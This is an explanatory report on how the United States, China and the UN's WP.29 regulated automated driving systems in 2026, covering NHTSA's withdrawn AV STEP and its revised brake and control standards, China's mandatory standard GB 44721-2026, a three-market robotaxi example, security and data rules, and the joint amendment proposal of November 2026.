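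On 26 June 2026, two days after voting for a GTR built around the safety case, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP. According to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the agency expected few companies to take part. The Alliance had told NHTSA that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants, while the National Safety Council had wanted the programme to be compulsory. Commenters also disagreed about the role of the states and raised concerns about the independent assessors. The withdrawal ended the only federal proposal that would have had outsiders examine safety cases, though it does not rule out compulsory assessment.

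NHTSA's current plan relies on tests. On 10 March 2026, the day comments on the GTR closed, it announced a rulemaking on ADS performance that it expects to produce one or more new FMVSS. According to the rulemaking's entry (RIN 2127-AM99) in the federal agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA will identify "behavioral competencies", or things an ADS must be able to do, and objective, repeatable tests for each. The agenda classes the rulemaking as deregulatory although it would create a federal standard where none exists, presumably because a national approach could replace differing state laws.

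Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said in July that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. He hopes to finish the work before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. For October 2026, the agenda listed only an advance notice, which asks for ideas and evidence. A binding standard would still need a formal proposal, another round of comments and a final rule.

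Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) expresses doubt that NHTSA will finish in time. The agency's earlier AV STEP proposal supports this doubt, since it stated that the data, methods and metrics for such standards did not yet exist. NHTSA is still researching methods for assessing ADS safety.

Neither the agenda entry nor the 31 July notice links this rulemaking to the GTR. The notice reports the American yes vote under "Other Activities" and praises the GTR as a roadmap that could spare manufacturers from redoing their safety work for each country, but it does not commit NHTSA to adopting any part of the GTR. The agency could still incorporate the GTR into the performance rulemaking, though so far it has presented the two as separate projects.

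### Removing the brake pedal

NHTSA has moved faster to revise older standards that assume a human driver. The table lists the changes it proposed or planned between March and July 2026 for vehicles without manual controls, according to NHTSA and Sidley.

| FMVSS | Subject | Stage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | gear selection | proposed 16 March | no display of the gear position |
| 103, 104 | windscreen defrosting and wiping | proposed 16 March | vehicles exempt |
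| 110 | tyre information | proposed 1 April | placard on the left if there is no driver's side |
| 135 | brakes | proposed 26 June | no pedal or manual parking brake control |
| 111 | rear visibility | on the July agenda | functional requirements for detecting test objects |
| 126 | stability control | on the July agenda | adaptation of rules that assume a steering wheel |
| 201, 208 | occupant protection | on the July agenda | review of the sun visor requirement |

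The brake proposal shows how NHTSA can adapt an objective standard to a driverless car. FMVSS 135 currently measures stopping distance from the moment a driver applies force to the pedal. For a car without a pedal, the measurement would start when the ADS sends the electronic command to brake. The permitted distance would stay the same. WP.29 made similar adjustments to its older rules on the day of the ADS votes. Neither set of changes tests whether the system brakes when it should.

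In late October, NHTSA proposed further equipment rules, including cyan lights, for vehicles that only an ADS can drive, according to Carter's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (2026).

These amendments will also reduce NHTSA's oversight. Today, a company that wants to sell a robotaxi without a brake pedal needs an exemption from FMVSS 135. NHTSA publishes the application, invites comments and must find that the exemption serves the public interest. Since June 2025 it has also been able to attach operating conditions that it can change as the system develops, for example by first allowing only a small, low-speed service. This is the closest American procedure to an assessment before sale. Once the amended standards take effect, a robotaxi that meets them will no longer need an exemption, and NHTSA will lose one of its few chances to examine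 an ADS before it carries passengers. A robotaxi that keeps its ordinary controls and meets every FMVSS already needs no exemption.

### Congress and the calendar

The objectivity requirement is in a statute, so Congress could change it or give NHTSA separate power to demand and review safety cases. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390), which would expand NHTSA's authority over vehicles with an ADS and aim to replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes the following year and a half as an uncommon opportunity for industry to shape vehicle safety rules.

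The United States could take a long time to adopt the ADS text, judging by its record on GTR No. 20, which covers the electrical safety of electric vehicles. WP.29 established that GTR in 2018, and NHTSA published the final rule based on it, FMVSS 305a, on 20 December 2024, more than six years later. According to MEMA (2026), the trade association for vehicle suppliers, the rule incorporated performance concepts from the GTR while keeping self-certification. MEMA expects the ADS text to need a new FMVSS too, and wants NHTSA to keep self-certification again.

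One case cannot establish a typical delay. Electrical safety can also be measured physically, so NHTSA did not have to convert a safety case into an objective standard. NHTSA's leaders now treat automated vehicles as a priority, and if the agency met Morrison's target, it would have a performance standard within about two and a half years of the Geneva vote. But that standard might contain little of the GTR.

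The 1998 Agreement sets an earlier date for an official answer. If the United States has neither adopted nor rejected GTR No. 26 by 24 June 2027, it has until 23 August to report what steps it has taken and when it expects to decide.

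## China's mandatory standard and the limits on selling one vehicle everywhere (June to December 2026)

China issued a binding standard on automated driving 36 days after it voted for GTR No. 26. The standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. ("GB" marks a mandatory national standard and "GB/T" a recommended one.) Chinese officials say the standard closely matches the global rule, which China helped to write. A robotaxi developed to meet the global rule would still need separate admission to the Chinese market, and security rules can keep a vehicle out of a country even if it drives safely.

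### China's part in writing the rule

China is a vice-chair of GRVA and supplied one of the drafting group's six co-chairs. In 2024, it was one of the six parties that jointly asked for permission to develop the GTR, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) organised research institutes and companies to contribute. *Automated driving global code greenlit* (Ma, 2026) reports that they submitted dozens of technical proposals and shared data from test tracks, public roads and trials in which vehicles exchange information with roadside equipment. One Chinese paper from October 2025, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, proposed changes to the provisions on confirmatory testing.

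Official accounts in China claim a larger role for China. An MIIT statement from August, translated by Zhitong Finance (2026), describes the GTR as "spearheaded by China". Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) credits China with leading the drafting of its core contents. However, China's delegate thanked all six co-chairs at the June session, according to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs. The Beijing News report by 张 (2026), *我国牵头制定！首个自动驾驶系统全球技术法规获批发布*, says in its headline that China led the work but names six joint leaders in its text.

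The session record is the better evidence of who led. Dozens of proposals are a serious contribution, but the number does not show how many the group accepted or how many the other five parties made. François Guichard, GRVA's secretary, called China's role "significant and constructive" in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), which is consistent with China having been a joint leader.

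### What GB 44721-2026 requires

MIIT started work on the standard in 2025, while the UN group was still drafting. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's delegate told GRVA in January 2026 that the national rule built on the draft GTR, with "additional and more detailed provisions". MIIT published a near-final version on 16 June and closed the comment period on 24 June, the day of the Geneva vote.

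The standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi's, needs no person to take over while operating within the conditions its maker designed it for. The standard does not cover automated parking, for which MIIT is preparing a separate standard.

Like the GTR, the standard requires a safety management system, a mix of simulation, track and road tests, and a "safety file", the Chinese counterpart of the safety case. Judging by the June draft, it does not require particular sensors. Ian (2026), in *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*, corrected online claims that the draft would force Level 4 vehicles to carry lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

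China added several things of its own:

- **Separate rules for each level.** A Level 3 system must monitor whether the driver is able to take over. A draft outlined in IGARR's *China* (2026) had one annex of extra requirements for Level 3 on expressways and another for Level 4.
- **User information and training.** A manual is not enough. Manufacturers must also explain the system's limits and the user's role on their websites and on the vehicle's display, among other channels.
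- **Standardised test scenarios.** MIIT describes these as a unified system suited to Chinese traffic.
- **Remote assistance.** According to TechNode, the final text covers this kind of support, in which staff at a distance help a vehicle that continues to drive itself.

### How closely it matches the UN text

Ma reported in July that the standard "fully aligns with the core technical content" of the GTR. An Tiecheng, chairman of the China Automotive Technology and Research Center, was more modest, telling Li (2026) in *ADS rules in place with key Chinese input* that the standard "incorporates and localizes" the GTR's core provisions. Four requirements show how the standard differs from the GTR.

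The Chinese standard requires nearly the same level of safety as the UN rule. The UN's benchmark is a competent and careful driver, while the MIIT statement in Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) gives the Chinese benchmark as a qualified and attentive driver. An attentive driver can still take risks, so "careful" might demand slightly more. But the Chinese standard also forbids unreasonable risk to users and other people on the road, which probably makes up the difference.

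Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* describes the UN framework as covering Levels 3 to 5, whereas China's standard stops at Level 4. Level 5 would mean driving anywhere a person could, so its omission matters little for robotaxis, which operate within set areas and conditions.

The texts differ most on testing. The GTR lets each government decide whether to require confirmatory tests, while China requires them and has a third party carry them out. The Chinese tests follow national standards GB/T 41798 for tracks, GB/T 44719 for roads and GB/T 47025 for simulation. A vehicle could satisfy the GTR in another country without undergoing these tests.

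China has moved ahead of the UN group on remote assistance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom was still asking the group to agree on terms in October 2026. It proposed distinguishing remote assistance from remote driving, observing a fleet and remotely switching off a vehicle's automated features. It also suggested possible new requirements for what an ADS should do when expected remote assistance does not arrive.

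The claim of full alignment therefore holds mainly in one direction, since a vehicle that meets the Chinese standard should meet most of the GTR's core requirements, but one that meets the GTR may still fail in China. The 1998 Agreement permits such stricter rules. SESEC, the European standards office in China, reached a similar view in *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) and advised European companies to look for differences from the international requirements and estimate the cost of compliance.

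### How China would enforce it

SESEC expects MIIT to enforce the standard when it decides whether to admit a vehicle model to the market. Assessors first review the company's ability to manage safety and then examine the safety file, and a testing organisation checks the vehicle itself. Companies may not produce, import or sell a model that fails.

The June draft required new models to comply from the day the standard took effect. According to SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026), it gave models that already had approval another 13 months, which would give them until August 2028.

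MIIT can also attach conditions to admission that limit where and how fast a car may drive itself. In December 2025 it admitted its first two Level 3 models, both electric saloons. Changan's may drive itself only in a single lane, in congestion, at up to 50 km/h on certain expressways in Chongqing. The model from Arcfox, a BAIC brand, may drive itself at up to 80 km/h on designated highways in Beijing.

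The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would add duties for vehicles on the road. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide whose compiler used language models and consulted experts in China, summarises its nine articles on automated driving:

- Before MIIT admits a model or the authorities allow its import, a qualified institution would have to test whether it obeys traffic rules.
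- If the vehicle broke a traffic rule while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer would answer for the violation. A company that blamed something other than the ADS would have to prove it.
- Police investigating a crash could obtain the vehicle's data.
- Authorities could suspend or ban the use of an ADS that posed a road safety risk, and could require a recall.

On 3 September, the Chinese authorities opened a consultation on a mandatory standard for the traffic-rule test. China's regulators have an easier starting point than NHTSA because China has a national traffic law. The legislature gave a revision of that law a first reading in August and took comments until 26 September, but it was still a draft in late November.

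### One robotaxi in three markets

Suppose a German company develops a Level 4 electric robotaxi with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals. It wants to operate the vehicle in Hamburg, Phoenix and Shanghai from late 2027.

The company could reuse much of its safety work in all three cities. This includes the description of its safety management system, its analysis of what happens when a camera or computer fails, and the laboratory tests behind that analysis. It also includes the simulation software and the evidence that the software reproduces the vehicle's real behaviour. Track tests of basic manoeuvres may be reusable too, if the next assessor accepts the test conditions.

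Evidence about traffic is harder to transfer. Driving thousands of kilometres in Hamburg does little to show how the robotaxi would handle Shanghai's junctions or an American school bus. The company would need new road tests and simulated scenarios, and new sections of the safety case on local traffic law.

The legal steps differ even where the evidence is the same:

| Step | Germany | United States | China |
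|---|---|---|---|
| Decision before sale | approval authority | manufacturer | MIIT |
| Rule for the ADS | UN Regulation No. 185, in force on 30 January 2027 at the earliest | no federal performance standard yet | GB 44721-2026, from 1 July 2027 |
| Review of the safety case | authority or its technical service | no federal review before sale | assessors in the admission procedure |
| Brakes | approval under Regulation 13-H | self-certification to FMVSS 135 | Chinese standards |
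| Where the result counts | parties applying the same UN Regulation | United States | China |

In Germany, the ADS approval would be one of many. The EU's framework law for new vehicles, Regulation 2018/858 (EUR-Lex), governs approval of the complete vehicle as well as its systems and components. The operator would also need permission under German law for the area it wanted to serve.

Japan would have to accept the German approval if it applies Regulation No. 185, but the approval would not be valid in the United States or China. In Phoenix, the company could keep the certificate as evidence of careful work, but it would still have to certify the car to the American standards itself and comply with Arizona's rules. In Shanghai, MIIT would not have to accept the German authority's assessment of the safety case, and the car would also have to pass the Chinese tests.

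In Shanghai, a driverless vehicle admitted by MIIT would still be subject to the city's staffing rules, which affect the price of a ride more than the design of the car. The city's measures for testing and demonstrating automated vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, require by default one remote safety officer for each driverless vehicle. With official approval, one officer may supervise up to three. If a driverless vehicle becomes stranded, staff must be sent to it within 15 minutes.

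An Tiecheng expects the GTR to cut compliance costs because manufacturers will no longer have to adapt products to different technical requirements. He gave no figure, but he is probably right about the design work. The company in this example would still go through two government assessments and one self-certification, and a fault found in Shanghai could force it to revise the evidence it had filed in Germany.

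### Barriers that more testing cannot remove

The obstacles described so far are technical, and a company can overcome them by spending more on tests and documents. Security rules depend instead on who supplies the software or where the data goes.

The US Commerce Department issued its rule on connected vehicles in January 2025. As issued, it bans the import and sale of connected passenger cars whose automated driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. This ban starts with model year 2027, and a related ban on hardware that connects the car to outside networks starts with model year 2030. Also from model year 2027, manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new connected cars in the United States, even cars they build there, unless the department makes an exception.

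If the German company bought its driving software from a Chinese supplier, it might win approval in Germany and admission in China but still be barred from selling the robotaxi in Phoenix. It would have to replace the software for the American market. It would then lose much of the evidence it had hoped to reuse, because test results for one driving system do not show how another will behave.

China's rules concern data more than the nationality of suppliers. A robotaxi continuously records its position and surroundings, so it also works as a mapping device. On 28 September 2026 the authorities issued two mandatory standards, GB 48319-2026 and GB 48320-2026, on how connected vehicles collect and process such data. They take effect on 1 October 2027. A broader standard on vehicle data security is open for comment until 19 December 2026, with a proposed start date of 1 July 2028. Chinese regulations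 from 2021 already require companies to store "important" automotive data in China and undergo a security assessment before sending it abroad.

A foreign company can comply with these data rules, for example by keeping a separate data centre and engineering team in China, but it would find it harder to combine data from its vehicles in Shanghai and Hamburg. This could weaken the monitoring that the GTR relies on after a vehicle goes into service, since engineers in Germany might not see the full recording of a near miss in China.

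Some security rules are technical. GB 44495-2024, for example, sets requirements and tests for protecting vehicles from cyberattacks, which any manufacturer can try to meet. Changes to the GTR could bring such rules closer together, but they could not settle whether the US government trusts a Chinese supplier or how much road data China allows out of the country.

### The joint proposal of November 2026

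The United States and China have kept working together on the technical rules. For WP.29's session of 17–20 November, they joined Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom in asking for authority to prepare amendments to GTR No. 26 and Regulation No. 185. The proposal provides for at least two rounds, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Intermediate drafts would be due at GRVA by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. WP.29 would still have to vote on the proposed amendments.

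In early December, WP.29's public documents did not show whether the forum had granted the request. The work does not seem in doubt, because in September GRVA had already extended the drafting group for three years. The group plans its first session of the new phase in The Hague from 7 to 11 December, and the agenda on GlobalAutoRegs includes a report on the November meeting.

The members have proposed substantial additions as well as corrections. The European Commission wants manufacturers to have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, such as a faulty software update. It also wants to divide responsibilities more clearly between the company that designs an ADS and the one that operates it. Finally, it proposes mutual recognition of safety management certificates, which could spare companies repeated audits, but the United States and China would have to agree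 to this outside the 1998 Agreement.

The Commission is also looking for warning signs that appear before a crash. It presented research that used data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measurements separated crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. If countries adopted the same indicators, regulators in Washington and Beijing could compare fleets without agreeing on who approves a car.

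China and the United States are also writing national guidance on some of the same subjects. In November a Chinese standards committee opened a consultation on six guidance documents about AI in vehicles, including how to develop and test end-to-end systems. NHTSA told the drafting group in October that its updated voluntary guidance might cover safety cases, safety management and remote assistance. The agency is taking comments until 31 July 2027. Each country could bring its guidance to Geneva, but each could also become reluctant to change its own version before the group has agreed on a common one.

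The UN's guidance document is meant to limit such differences between those who apply the rules, though it will not be binding. GRVA adopted it in September, and the workshops have revised it since. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* summarises one addition, which explains what it means for an ADS to perform the driving task in "real time" and confirms that the system may combine sensor readings with other information such as maps.

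China's standard will have been in force for a year and a half by the time the final amendments are due at GRVA. If the new UN text differs from it, China will have to decide whether to revise a standard that its manufacturers have only recently learned to meet.
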